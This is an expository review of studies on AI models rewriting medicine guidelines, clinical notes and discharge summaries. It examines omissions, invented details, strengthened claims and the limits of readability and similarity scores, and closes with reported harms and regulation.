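$$1.0430\sqrt{30 \times \frac{72}{29}} + 3.1291 \approx 12.13$$

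Removing one safety warning has improved a guideline's readability score by almost half as much as GPT-4's revisions did on average. Hospitals face the same problem when they use these scores to judge simplified consent forms, because a form can score better after losing safety information.

Ratings of understandability have a similar weakness, because a false statement can be just as clear as a true one. The pharmacists had both versions, but this part of their task was to say which was easier to understand. A shorter list of side effects is easier to take in than a full one. The researchers were not surprised that omissions and better readability go together, because removing complex ideas makes a text simpler.

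The similarity scores, which compared each revision with its source, were not much better indicators of errors. The researchers used BERTScore, which matches each word or part of a word in one text with similar ones in the other. Scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.96, and three guidelines fell below the 0.9 minimum set in the prompt. But the guideline for amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug, scored 0.95 and was one of the four where the pharmacists' error reports were concentrated. The two guidelines with no reported errors scored 0.92 and 0.94. Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi suggest that future systems calculate the score separately and reject any revision below a threshold, but a threshold of 0.9 would not have excluded the amiodarone revision.

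### Testing guidelines on the people who use them

User testing measures whether readers can find and understand what they need. Jones, Franklin and colleagues tested the guidelines for voriconazole and for aminophylline, which opens the airways, with 30 nurses in three rounds of ten. They gave the drugs made-up names so that the nurses could not rely on memory. Each nurse answered 17 questions, such as which bag to use for a 600 mg dose, and the researchers revised the guidelines after each round. Nurses failed to find or understand the information for 36 of 170 answers in the first round and for three in the last.

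The process can also expose revisions that only look like improvements. After the first round, nurses asked for a summary of the key information, so the researchers added one. In the next round, most nurses said they would not read past the summary and worried about missing something important, so the researchers removed it. A readability score could not have revealed this problem, and three pharmacists comparing two versions might have missed it.

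There is also evidence that user testing changes what nurses do. Jones, McGrogan and colleagues asked 273 nurses and midwives, on duty in their own departments, to prepare a voriconazole infusion and give it to a training arm. They randomly assigned each participant to the current guideline or a user-tested version containing the same information. With the user-tested version, 48% of participants made no errors in the steps that depended on the guideline, compared with 20% with the current one. In those steps, 49% made at least one moderate or severe error with the user-tested version and 59% with the current one, a difference that could be due to chance. The drug was unfamiliar and participants could not ask a colleague for help, so error rates on a real ward are probably lower.

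Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi had GPT-4 revise the original versions of the same two guidelines and compared the readability scores.

| Guideline and score | Original | GPT-4 | User-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aminophylline, SMOG | 11.7 | 11.8 | 11.0 |
| Aminophylline, Flesch-Kincaid | 9.7 | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| Voriconazole, SMOG | 11.9 | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| Voriconazole, Flesch-Kincaid | 10.5 | 10.3 | 7.9 |

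The user-tested guidelines scored better than GPT-4's on every measure, although two guidelines are too few for a firm conclusion. GPT-4 did worse even though its prompts drew on lessons from testing these same two guidelines. Stronger evidence for user testing than these scores is that nurses made fewer errors with guidelines revised that way, but nobody has run that experiment with GPT-4's versions. Jones, who led all three studies, sits on the guide's advisory board, so a test by an outside group would be useful.

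The main drawback of user testing is the work involved. Human authors have revised more than 300 of the guide's entries following the 2020 advice, but without user testing. Hospitals also write thousands of their own guidelines, often without experts in information design. Most medication errors linked to guidelines involve these local documents. The researchers propose a compromise in which a model suggests wording during user testing and people decide what to accept.

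### Would a newer model do better?

The results cover 22 guidelines of a single type and one model, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In *Beyond GPT-4*, a commentary on the study, Nelson and Wright (2026) argue that some errors came from the setup rather than from a basic flaw in AI revision. GPT-4 both edited each text and was responsible for keeping its edits faithful. Newer systems can have a second model criticise the first one's edits, and ordinary software can check units and values and detect missing sections.

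They are very likely right that a current model would make fewer errors than GPT-4. But they report no test of one on these guidelines, and their evidence for the improvement is OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 and a news story about benchmark records. Even with fewer errors, the revised text may be no easier to check. The strongest models in Laban and colleagues' experiments mostly corrupted text instead of deleting it, and the pharmacists agreed far less about changed meanings than about omissions.

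Nelson and Wright also think the study may understate the benefits, because the guide is already professionally edited, whereas hurriedly written local guidelines have more room for improvement. This is plausible, but a hospital without the staff to write a clear guideline may also lack the staff to compare the rewrite with the original line by line. Their suggestion that nurses judge future versions is easier to accept, since nurses are the main users and may care more about finding a number quickly than about completeness.

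*Evaluation of large language models in generating and optimizing educational materials* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 20 Chinese articles for families who give newborn babies oxygen at home. In November 2025, the researchers asked each chatbot to rewrite the articles in everyday words and short sentences for grandparents with little education. Two senior neonatal nurses scored the rewrites, and their scores showed that every chatbot made the articles significantly easier to understand.

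The chatbots also wrote material from scratch. When asked for the most everyday words and the lowest possible reading difficulty, all six wrote material that was significantly lower in quality than what they wrote without those instructions, and not meaningfully easier to understand.

The nurses scored quality, understandability, usefulness for action and medical accuracy, but did not count what each rewrite added or left out. They rated the chatbots' texts as more accurate than the original articles. Greater accuracy benefits families, but a rewrite can be more accurate than its source only if its content has changed.

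## Clinical notes rephrased by AI

A clinical note is a clinician's account of one patient's visit, examination or hospital stay. It is often the only record of what the clinician saw and thought that day, so a reader who doubts a sentence often cannot check it elsewhere, as they could look up a drug from a medicine guideline. If a model changes "left" to "right" while tidying the note, the author may be the only person who could notice, and the author has usually moved on to other patients by then.

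### Who relies on a note

Other clinicians use the note to decide what to do next. Hospital coders translate it into standard diagnosis codes, which support the bill. The note is also the official medical and legal record of the care and the reasoning behind it (*Preprocessing of Physician Notes by LLMs Improves Clinical Concept Extraction*, 2025), so in a dispute it is evidence of what the clinician knew and did.

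Readers of a clinical note need different details. A doctor on the night shift needs the current dose, while a medical coder may need to know which wrist the patient broke. In a lawsuit over a missed diagnosis, the word "possible" could show that the doctor had considered the disease but not confirmed it.

Errors in notes also spread because clinicians copy from earlier notes. The same paper cites a study in which 78% of the content in handover notes and 54% in progress notes came from previous notes. If a model changes a detail in one note, the change could therefore be copied into later notes that no model has rephrased.

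### Rephrasing 4.6 million hospital notes

Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) report the largest experiment on rewording clinical notes in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*. They used 4.6 million notes, totalling 1.4 billion words, from MIMIC, a research collection of real hospital records with identifying details removed. The notes included discharge summaries, radiology reports and nursing notes.

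Three small open models, Llama 3.1 (8B), Mistral v0.3 (7B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B), rephrased the notes. A hospital can run models of this size on its own computers without sending records to an outside company. The prompt asked for "a diverse paraphrase" in "high-quality English language", in the style of notes by medical professionals. It did not require the models to keep doses, dates or expressions of doubt. In the researchers' comparison of prompts, it changed the text about as much as one that explicitly asked for a "substantial revision".

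Each model rephrased the notes both whole and in chunks of about 150 words, which the researchers then put back together. They evaluated the results by comparing their language with that of the originals, training software to make predictions from the notes, and checking individual facts.

The rephrased notes had less specialist detail than the originals. They contained more general descriptive terms and fewer terms for medical devices and for spaces and junctions in the body. They were shorter but had longer sentences, and their readability scores indicated harder text.

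For the predictions, Liu and colleagues trained one program on the original notes and others on the rephrased versions, then tested each on the kind of notes it was trained on. Unfamiliar wording therefore can't explain a lower score on the rephrased notes. A lower score suggests that the information is missing or harder to find.

The table shows three of the four tasks. For deaths in hospital and readmissions within 30 days, the score is the chance that the program gives a higher risk to a random patient who died or was readmitted than to a random patient who was not. Guessing would score 0.5. For diagnosis codes, the score is F1, which combines the share of predicted codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that the program finds. A perfect score is 1 on both measures.

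| Notes | Death in hospital | Readmission | Diagnosis codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Llama, whole note | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Mistral, whole note | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Qwen, whole note | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Llama, chunks | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Mistral, chunks | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Qwen, chunks | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

Predictions of death and of the broad category that US hospitals use to bill for a stay were about as good from the rephrased notes as from the originals. Readmission is a weaker test because even the original notes gave a score not far above guessing (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.69). A rewrite could therefore lose a lot of relevant information without clearly lowering the score.

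Rephrasing lowered performance much more in diagnosis coding, where the program had to choose from almost 8,000 codes. Its score fell by 4 to 11 points when the models rephrased whole notes. Many of these codes depend on small details. For example, US hospitals use different codes for a broken left wrist and a broken right wrist, but the side doesn't affect an estimate of whether the patient will survive. A hospital that tested its rewriting tool only on broad predictions could miss important changes like these.

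A coder who works from a less specific note may choose a vaguer code, and the hospital may receive less money. If the rewrite adds a condition the patient never had, the hospital may bill for it. Liu and colleagues did not measure either effect on actual bills.

They also had a model rephrase its own output five times. The readmission score stayed stable, but the coding score fell gradually, sometimes by a large margin. This matters for notes that clinicians copy forward and tidy again at each visit.

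### More detail, more false statements

Rephrasing in chunks recovered 60% to 76% of the lost coding score, depending on the model. A short passage contains less to leave out, but it also gives the model less context, so the model may fill a gap with a plausible detail when the correct one is in another chunk.

The fact-check measured both effects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro broke each original and each rewrite into short statements, such as "The patient has been having shortness of breath", and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether one text supported the statements in the other. The two main scores are

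$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{statements in the rewrite that the original supports}}{\text{all statements in the rewrite}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{statements in the original that the rewrite supports}}{\text{all statements in the original}}$$

Low precision suggests that the rewrite added, altered or strengthened claims, and low recall suggests that it left information out. The table covers discharge summaries of more than 2,000 words. The last column is an estimate from the published averages.

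| Model and method | Precision | Recall | Statements per rewrite | Unsupported statements per rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, whole note | 90% | 31% | 101 | about 10 |
| Llama, chunks | 87% | 79% | 297 | about 39 |
| Mistral, whole note | 96% | 72% | 186 | about 8 |
| Mistral, chunks | 94% | 78% | 251 | about 16 |

When Llama rephrased a long summary in one go, it left out more than two thirds of the facts. Rephrasing it in chunks preserved most of them, and precision fell by less than four percentage points. But the chunked rewrite contained almost three times as many statements, so the number of unsupported ones roughly quadrupled. Mistral omitted much less to begin with, and chunking raised its recall by six percentage points while doubling the number of unsupported statements.

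Which version is safer depends on whether the reader has the original note. A reader who has it can look up what a short rewrite left out. A doctor who has only the rewrite may be better off with a vague note than with one that contains 39 unsupported statements, though a missing allergy could be as dangerous as any of those statements.

The fact-check covered only 25 notes, and the table is based on just five of them. No clinician compared the complete texts, and Gemini may have misjudged some statements. Liu and colleagues call the fact-check exploratory. The omissions are the best-supported result because the coding task showed the same pattern in a much larger set of patients.

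The models are also weak by current standards. Liu and colleagues tried two others of the same generation, including the larger Mixtral, and got similar results. They did not test the leading commercial models, which would very likely omit less.

### Errors of context, time and measurement

One of the three researchers, who has a background in medical informatics, read samples of the unsupported statements and sorted them into types. The most common type was misunderstood context. One original note suggested that a patient had probably had a stroke, and the rewrite stated that an MRI scan had "confirmed" it. In another note, a patient said he had no symptoms from low blood sugar, although the note described some. The rewrite stated as fact that he had none.

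Some rewrites attached a detail to the wrong person or place. A physical therapist had cleared one patient to leave for rehabilitation, but the rewrite attributed the clearance to an occupational therapist. A follow-up appointment with a family doctor became one with a gastroenterologist. If a clinic relied on the second error, the patient might wait for an appointment that nobody had made.

The models also confused past and present. They described a current smoker as a former smoker and gave an earlier pulse as the most recent one. Notes often list several readings of the same measurement with little explanation, so a model that writes them out as sentences has to match each reading to a time. One rewrite gave a blood pressure from the emergency department as the pressure at discharge, an error that could make an unstable patient look ready to go home or a stable one look unready.

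Shorthand led to errors in reported measurements. Doctors may write a row of numbers without labels because colleagues know the usual order. One model reported 142, a blood pressure reading, as the number of breaths per minute. It then combined a breathing rate of 18 with an oxygen level of 96%, miscopied as 97, into a blood pressure of "18/97". Any clinician would see that these values are impossible, but a wrong but plausible value would be much harder to spot and is probably more dangerous.

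A few errors may come from the anonymisation of the data. One model called a patient "Mr. John Doe" where the record had no name. Another wrote that a patient had one or two drinks a day, where the original had a privacy mask instead of a number. The researchers had replaced such masks with blanks, so the model was probably filling a gap. A hospital's own notes would not have these blanks, but they do have missing values, and a model might fill those too.

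### A narrower request for neurology notes

The 2025 study of physician notes used a narrower prompt and had a much more reassuring result. In it, OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote 1,618 notes from a neurology clinic, mostly about patients with multiple sclerosis. The instructions were to expand abbreviations, correct spelling and grammar "while preserving meaning", sort the content under fixed headings, and replace non-standard terms with standard ones.

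On average, GPT-4o expanded 12.6 abbreviations per note, corrected 4.9 grammar errors and 3.3 spelling errors, and replaced 3.1 non-standard terms. In the published sample, it expanded "PERRL" to "Pupils equal, round, and reactive to light" and changed "L" to "left" in the description of a patient who could not look fully to that side. The edited passage is easier to read, and its findings are unchanged.

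The title of the paper goes on to promise improvement "without information loss". The direct evidence for this is an expert review of 100 randomly chosen notes, about 6% of the total, which found that the meaning had survived and that GPT-4o had invented nothing. Finding no errors in 100 notes does not rule out errors in the rest. If a share p of all the notes contained one, the chance of a clean sample would be

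$$(1 - p)^{100}$$

This is about 5% when p is 2.95%. At 95% confidence, up to about 3% of the notes, or 48 of the 1,618, could therefore contain an error. This limit assumes that the reviewers caught every error. The paper does not report how many people reviewed each note or how often they agreed. The pharmacists who compared GPT-4's medicine guidelines with the originals frequently disagreed about whether the meaning had changed, although judging this was their main task.

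At least one correction in the paper is debatable. GPT-4o replaced "feeling blue" with "symptoms of depression", which the researchers present as correcting a non-standard term. But the patient may only have had a bad week. A later doctor or an insurer could read the new wording as a sign of mental illness, whereas the original left that question open. The prompt permitted this change, so a prompt that limits the edits can still let the model strengthen a claim if one of the permitted edits requires interpretation.

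Expanding abbreviations carries a similar risk. The paper's examples of abbreviations GPT-4o expanded include "BPD", which can stand for borderline personality disorder, though some clinicians use it for bipolar disorder. A reader who sees the abbreviation can ask which one the author meant, but once the model has written out one of them, the reader can't tell from the expanded term that the original was ambiguous. The prompt included an instruction to keep common abbreviations in parentheses, which helps if GPT-4o follows it.

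*Preprocessing of Physician Notes by LLMs Improves Clinical Concept Extraction* also measured how well Doc2Hpo, a separate program that looks for terms from a standard medical list, could find neurological signs and symptoms in the notes. Its F1 score rose from 0.40 on the raw notes to 0.61 on the edited ones. Recall rose only from 0.61 to 0.68. The published averages imply that precision rose from about 0.30 to about 0.55, so most of the gain came from fewer false matches.

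This is good evidence that edited notes suit the program better, but much weaker evidence that the notes kept their meaning. GPT-4o both edited the notes and produced the list of correct answers, which people then reviewed. Notes rewritten in the model's usual vocabulary will tend to match an answer list in the same vocabulary. Because the list contained only signs and symptoms, a changed dose or date would not have affected the score.

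The two studies don't show that the narrower request made the difference, because the neurology clinic also used a stronger model and its researchers did not count facts. Chen and Chen's experiment with short messages is better evidence that setting limits helps, because it gave the same models different requests. A fair test on clinical notes would give one model both prompts, then check every dose, date, side and negation.

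GPT-4o returned a list of its corrections with each note. The law firm in the Connecticut appeals apparently had no such list. A busy doctor can use the list to decide where to look first, but it may leave out a change because the model generates it the same way as the note. Ordinary software that compares the two versions would show every change.

### Notes written from a consultation

In much of the research on AI and clinical notes, the model writes the note from a recorded consultation. This is summarising rather than rewriting, because most of what people say should be left out. The research is still useful here because doctors have checked the notes sentence by sentence.

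*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 experiments in which GPT-4 wrote notes from the same 25 mock primary care consultations. The prompts and procedures varied between experiments, which produced 450 notes in total. Two doctors from a group of 50 checked each note against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The researchers worked for a company with a note-writing product and started from that product's original prompts.

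The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of the notes' 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712, or 3.45%, contained relevant information that the notes had left out. An error was "major" if, uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and otherwise "minor". The team then graded the major errors on a scale borrowed from medical device safety assessment that accounts for how badly an error could injure someone and how many patients it could affect.

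| | Total | Major | Major errors per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 | 84 (44%) | 0.19 |
| Omissions | 1,712 | 286 (17%) | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was much more likely than an omission to be major. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. A doctor who checks the finished note only for false statements would miss these omissions. The 3.45% omission rate also understates how often relevant information was left out, because the 49,590 sentences it is based on include greetings and small talk that no note should contain.

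Thirty per cent of the hallucinations were negations, which contradicted something said in the consultation. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note with the next steps for colleagues and patients.

The prompt greatly affected omissions. An early version included the warning that every decision was "life or death and must be 100% accurate". A later one dropped this line and gave specific rules, such as to include all important negations, preserve quantities, and mark the status of a problem as "unknown" if the transcript did not state it. Major omissions across the 25 notes fell from 24 to 10, and major hallucinations from 4 to 1, though the drop in hallucinations could be chance. Several things changed at once, but the result fits Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that a general plea for accuracy does not help.

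GPT-4's notes got worse when it first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. These notes contained 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. Each extra step was apparently another chance to lose or distort information, and the second step could not recover what the first had dropped. The same could happen at a hospital that has one model summarise a note and another polish the summary.

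Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best versions made fewer errors than clinicians do, but they compare only the AI's major errors with an earlier study's count of all errors, which was one error and four omissions per human-written note. With minor omissions included, the notes produced using the prompt with the specific rules were missing about 3.4 items each. That is slightly better than four, but the two studies used different reviewers and possibly different standards. The model is also old, so neither the 1.47% nor the comparison with humans is strong evidence about products on sale today.

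Published hallucination rates in medical summarising range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies. Part of this range reflects how researchers count, since some rates are a share of sentences and others a share of claims or notes.

### When an inference counts as a hallucination

Another reason is that some checkers allow more inference than others. *Beyond Literal Summarization*, by a company that sells clinical documentation software, argues that strict checking penalizes good medical practice. For example, a patient may describe pain "after I eat" and the note calls it postprandial pain, or the patient may name a branded drug and the note gives the generic name. A strict checker may count both as hallucinations, and a developer who tunes a model to pass that checker could end up with notes that repeat the patient's words and leave out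 the diagnosis.

The argument is right about synonyms. It is less convincing about the rest of the sample note that the paper prints. Several statements in it go beyond the conversation, and they are not all sound inferences:

| In the conversation | In the note |
|---|---|
| The pain "sometimes wakes me up" | "frequently awakening him from sleep" |
| The patient smoked for about fifteen years | "15 pack-year history" |
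| The doctor orders tests and names no diagnosis | "Peptic ulcer disease", with no "likely" |
| The doctor does not mention a specialist | "Consider gastroenterology referral" if symptoms persist |
| Nobody gives the patient's age | "54-year-old male" |

Changing "sometimes" to "frequently" is an error, but the invented pack-year figure is more serious. A pack-year means one pack of cigarettes a day for a year, and nobody asked the patient how many he smoked. At two packs a day, he would have 30 pack-years. US guidelines recommend lung cancer screening from 20 pack-years for people of his apparent age who stopped smoking within the past 15 years, so the invented figure could exclude him from a scan he should have. The paper's rules count a specific dose or duration with no basis in the conversation as a hallucination, and there seems to be no reason to treat pack-years differently.

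The age may have come from the patient's file and be correct. The diagnosis is a reasonable guess, but the paper's example of an acceptable inference is "likely" ulcer disease, and the note omits "likely". The paper also reports that its more lenient judge caught an invented family history of bowel cancer and a false allergy, but neither is in the printed note. The examples used to show that the judge is safe are therefore much cruder than the errors a reader can find in the note.

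Medical plausibility is not enough, because a note also records what a particular doctor decided. The lenient judge accepts the suggested referral because sending a patient with persistent symptoms to a specialist is standard care. But if the symptoms persist, the doctor makes no referral, and the patient turns out to have cancer, the record would suggest that the doctor had planned a referral and failed to arrange it, when the doctor had never considered one.

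### Documented harm and who is responsible

There appears to be no publicly documented case, or published regulatory finding, of AI harming a patient by rewording an existing clinical note. The closest incidents involve AI summaries and AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the note.

Nolan (2025) reported that a London patient without diabetes was invited to a diabetic screening. Anima Health's AI tool, Annie, had generated a summary for his record that wrongly listed diabetes and suspected heart disease and included a made-up hospital address. The health service called it a one-off human error. The known harm was a wrong record and an unnecessary invitation. The patient found the mistake after asking about the invitation, but someone with a less surprising false diagnosis might have attended the screening.

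In Australia, a patient complained about a letter that her urologist had sent without properly checking what an AI scribe had written, and the urologist apologised. The account comes from a news story reposted by forum user Phoenixz@lemmy.ca, so it deserves some caution. Australia's regulator of medical practitioners says clinicians must always check a scribe's output.

Official reviews have found errors in AI notes but no injured patients. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) describes an audit in Ontario, Canada, that examined tests of government-recommended scribes on two simulated consultations. The scribes regularly produced incorrect, incomplete or invented information that the auditor general thought could lead to harmful treatment. According to Gluckstein's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*, officials replied that nobody had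 reported patient harm linked to the roughly 5,000 physicians in the province's programme.

A lack of reported harm would be weak evidence of safety. A wrong dose in a note looks the same whether a doctor or a model put it there, and investigators of an injury may not know that anyone used AI. *The use of ambient voice technology in hospitals*, by England's health safety investigator HSSIB, found indications that the routes for reporting AI-related incidents are not yet mature enough to show whether emerging risks are being identified. HSSIB is now examining how AI scribes have contributed, or may contribute, to patient harm. Bird & Bird's *AI Scribes in the NHS* dates the launch of that investigation to 6 August 2026.

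Near misses are even less visible. The Medical Republic's *The 10% nobody is counting* says that doctors constantly correct scribes' mistakes but nobody counts them, and suggests that vendors add a button for reporting errors. Vendors have little reason to do so, since an accurate error rate could put off customers. Rewriting with a general chatbot is even harder to track because the hospital may not know it happened.

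Device regulation offers only partial protection. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports that Britain's medicines regulator does not count a program that only transcribes speech as a medical device, but may count one that suggests a diagnosis or treatment. Australia's regulator also exempts tools that only "scribe", according to Pursuit's *We need to regulate the ‘Wild West’ of medical AI scribes*. A tool that rewords notes does not fit neatly into either category, because its makers would call it an editor, but it can in effect make a diagnosis by changing "possible" to "confirmed".

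Much of the legal risk therefore falls on the clinician who signs the note. Experts quoted by Healthcare Dive warn that scribes' errors could lead to malpractice claims, partly because a scribe resolves unclear statements without flagging them. A rewriting model can do the same with an ambiguous abbreviation or an unlabelled number. If the hospital keeps only the polished version, a doctor later accused of ignoring a symptom or a planned test may be unable to show that the original note was different.

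## Hospital records rewritten for patients

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary for the professionals who will take over their care. It covers the diagnosis, the treatment, any changes in medication and the next steps. Patients often get a copy, but many struggle to follow it, so researchers have used language models to rewrite discharge summaries and clinic notes as letters in plain language.

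A model rewriting a hospital record for a patient has to simplify the wording, shorten the text and explain the medical terms all at once. Patients are also less likely to catch an error than clinicians reading a polished note, and may take a clearly wrong dose that a doctor would probably query.

### The first test on real discharge summaries

*Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language* (Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2024) appears to be the earliest study to use a modern chatbot model to rewrite real patients' notes in language patients can understand. The researchers randomly selected 50 discharge summaries from NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system. They spent six weeks refining a prompt that asked GPT-4 to rewrite each summary as one page of questions and answers that a sixth-grader (aged 11 or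 12) could read.

The average length fell from 1,520 words to 338, and the Flesch-Kincaid grade from 11.0 to 6.2. Twenty-five junior doctors then compared the new versions with the originals, with two doctors reviewing each summary, for a total of 100 reviews. They rated the summary completely accurate in 54 reviews and entirely complete in 56, and raised a safety concern in 18. Those 18 reviews could concern between nine and 18 summaries.

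The doctors judged completeness by checking for eight elements, such as the reason for admission and any procedures. The list did not include medicines or follow-up appointments, because NYU Langone gives patients their instructions in a separate document, so a summary could count as complete without the details a patient most needs at home.

The accuracy figure is also unreliable. The two doctors agreed on whether a summary was completely accurate only 48% of the time, which is no better than chance (0.54² + 0.46² ≈ 50%).

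Of the 46 reviews that reported an inaccuracy, 24 described an omission and four a hallucination. One summary gave chest pain as the reason for coming to hospital, though the account of the hospital stay did not mention it. Another described the patient's treatment as "water pills for heart problems", which could suggest worsening heart failure, although the patient was only resuming their usual tablets.

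Zaretsky and colleagues worried more about hallucinations than omissions, because patients can find omitted details in the original record. This is weak reassurance. Patients need the rewrite because the original is hard to read, and they have no reason to look for a detail they don't know is missing.

### Psychiatric notes in empathetic language

*Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* (Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues, JMIR Mental Health, April 2026) describes the errors in more detail. The study used 63 outpatient notes, averaging 88 words, that 19 psychiatrists at a German hospital had written for colleagues. The researchers removed identifying details and translated the notes into English. After trying several models, they chose GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite the notes for patients because its output seemed closest to the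 clinical meaning.

The prompt specified "empathetic language" that patients could read without much effort or medical knowledge. It also instructed the model to include only information and judgments explicitly stated in the note, and to keep the original wording of assessments where possible. Three psychiatrists from the research team compared the rewrites with the originals and counted 134 errors in 20 randomly selected notes, or 6.7 per note.

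| Original note | GPT-3.5 Turbo's version | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| The family doctor is going on vacation | The vacation "may impact their ongoing care" | Addition |
| Patient forgot the appointment and apologizes | Patient "expressed regret" | Addition |
| Escitalopram (an antidepressant) 20 mg, "n3", meaning the package size | 20 mg "three times a day" | Alteration |
| Patient finds it hard to set boundaries with her mother | Patient's father finds it hard | Alteration |
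| "No suicidality" | Patient "does not express any suicidal thoughts" | Omission |

About half of the errors (68) were additions of speculation or emotion. In another 22, mostly alterations, the model credited actions to the wrong person or misread abbreviations and terms. The remaining 44 involved misread psychiatric terms and symptoms or confusing sentences, and are harder to classify. None of the published examples clearly strengthens a claim.

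The escitalopram prescription is the most dangerous example, because a patient who followed the rewritten note would take 60 mg a day, three times the usual maximum. The pharmacy label should prevent this, but the patient would have two conflicting instructions. Translation may have contributed to the error, since "N3" is a standard package size in Germany and means little in English.

The simpler wording of the suicide assessment loses clinical content. "No suicidality" rules out suicidal thoughts, intentions and behaviour, but the rewrite mentions only thoughts. It also presents the psychiatrist's assessment as something the patient expressed.

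Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues report finding no omissions, and partly credit their prompt, which they say emphasised preserving the entire content. But the prompt they published restricts what the model may add and contains no instruction to include everything. A more likely reason is that the rewrites were 39% longer than the originals, so there was little need to cut content.

Speculation appeared in 19 of the 20 notes, even though the prompt prohibited it. The request for empathy probably made the model more likely to speculate. One note recorded only a "supportive conversation" and nothing about how either person felt. The model called the conversation "compassionate" and added that it addressed any concerns the patient may have had. It could hardly have made such a brief note sound warmer without adding something.

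The count of 134 errors is uncertain because the psychiatrists' agreement was 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, and researchers usually want at least 0.67. Like Fleiss' kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement. Some of the errors would mislead a clinician more than the patient. For example, the patient knows whether she or her father struggles with her mother's visits, but she is much less likely to know that a new dose is wrong. A wrong account of the visits could still damage her trust in the psychiatrist.

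The researchers did not ask patients for their views. The psychiatrists on the team found the new notes more fluent and accessible, but the team ran no readability test. The researchers concluded that a clinician must check each note. They expect newer models to do better, which is very likely, as GPT-3.5 Turbo was already old when the study appeared.

### Why explaining invites additions

A discharge summary does not define terms that doctors already know, such as "kidney biopsy". A model that rewrites the summary as a letter for the patient has to add explanations from general medical knowledge, which may not fit that patient.

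Eisinger, Holderried and colleagues (2025), in *What's Going On With Me*, measured how much information GPT-4 adds when it rewrites discharge letters for patients. They wrote three fictional letters in German, about high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes and diabetic kidney disease, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one five times. Of the 860 sentences in the rewritten letters, 207 (24%) contained information that GPT-4 had added.

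Two doctors judged whether the sentences were medically correct. Of the 31 incorrect sentences, 22 contained information that GPT-4 had added. The published counts imply that about 11% of the sentences with added information were wrong, compared with about 1.5% of the rest.

Most of the additions were correct, and some were useful, such as the explanation that a biopsy takes a small sample of tissue. A rule against all additions would defeat the purpose of the letter. A better rule would let the model define terms, since definitions are the same for every patient, but require every instruction and every statement about the patient's condition to come from the source. Advice to drink two litres of water a day suits many people, but it could harm someone with heart failure whose doctor has told them to limit fluids.

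In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, Rust, Frings and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 20 real summaries from German heart patients and asked it to add personalised lifestyle recommendations. The originals contained 32 recommendations in total, and GPT-4o produced 410. Every patient received advice on diet, exercise and stress. Doctors considered the advice relevant in 92% of ratings but personalised in only 70%. One doctor asked whether the exercise advice suited a patient with Parkinson's disease.

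An explanation can also make a claim stronger than it was in the original. One of the fictional letters reported that an ultrasound of the pancreas "showed no signs of a mass". GPT-4 wrote that doctors had tested whether the pancreas had any issues, "which it does not". This ruled out every pancreatic problem, when the scan had only ruled out a mass. A patient who later developed symptoms might wait longer before seeing a doctor.

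### Why shortening invites omissions

Details that matter at home can be easy to cut because they are so short. Suppose a summary says: "Apixaban stopped 3 May after GI bleed. Review 17 May re restarting." Apixaban is a blood thinner, and a GI bleed is bleeding in the gut. A short version might read: "You had some bleeding in your gut. Your doctor will review your medicines." This is accurate and easy to read, but it doesn't tell a patient who still has apixaban at home to stop taking it. A patient who has stopped but misses the review may go without a drug they need to prevent a stroke.

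Eisinger and colleagues tested for this kind of loss by putting 72 pieces of safety information in their letters. Eleven were missing from most of the corresponding patient letters, and no patient letter included everything. Nine of the 11 were things patients needed to understand, such as the reason for an instruction, and the other two were simple facts to remember. Leaving out a reason can affect safety, because a patient who knows to avoid ibuprofen, but not that it can harm the kidneys, may take a similar painkiller instead.

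The errors in these studies vary with the change in text length. The word counts are averages, except those from Rust and colleagues, which are medians.

| Study | Words in original | Words in rewrite | Errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaretsky and colleagues | 1,520 | 338 | Six times as many omissions as hallucinations |
| Rust and colleagues, whole summary at once | 287 | 382 | Some missing doses |
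| Rust and colleagues, section by section | 287 | 866 | No missing doses |
| Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues | 88 | 122 | Mostly speculation and added emotion |

The studies used different models, prompts and ways of counting, so this is only a rough pattern. The two rows from Rust and colleagues are the fairest comparison because they use the same summaries and model. Doctors agreed that the rewrite was complete in 78% of ratings when GPT-4o worked on the whole summary and in 92% when it worked section by section. Agreement that it was correct fell from 85% to 80%. Both differences could be due to chance, but they resemble the results for rephrased hospital notes, where working in chunks preserved more facts but also produced more unsupported statements.

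A patient may not finish a letter three times as long as the original, and the longer versions still contained some serious errors. One doctor complained that a rewrite described two blood vessels as currently blocked when they had been blocked in the past. The researchers had removed dates to protect privacy, which probably made this mistake more likely.

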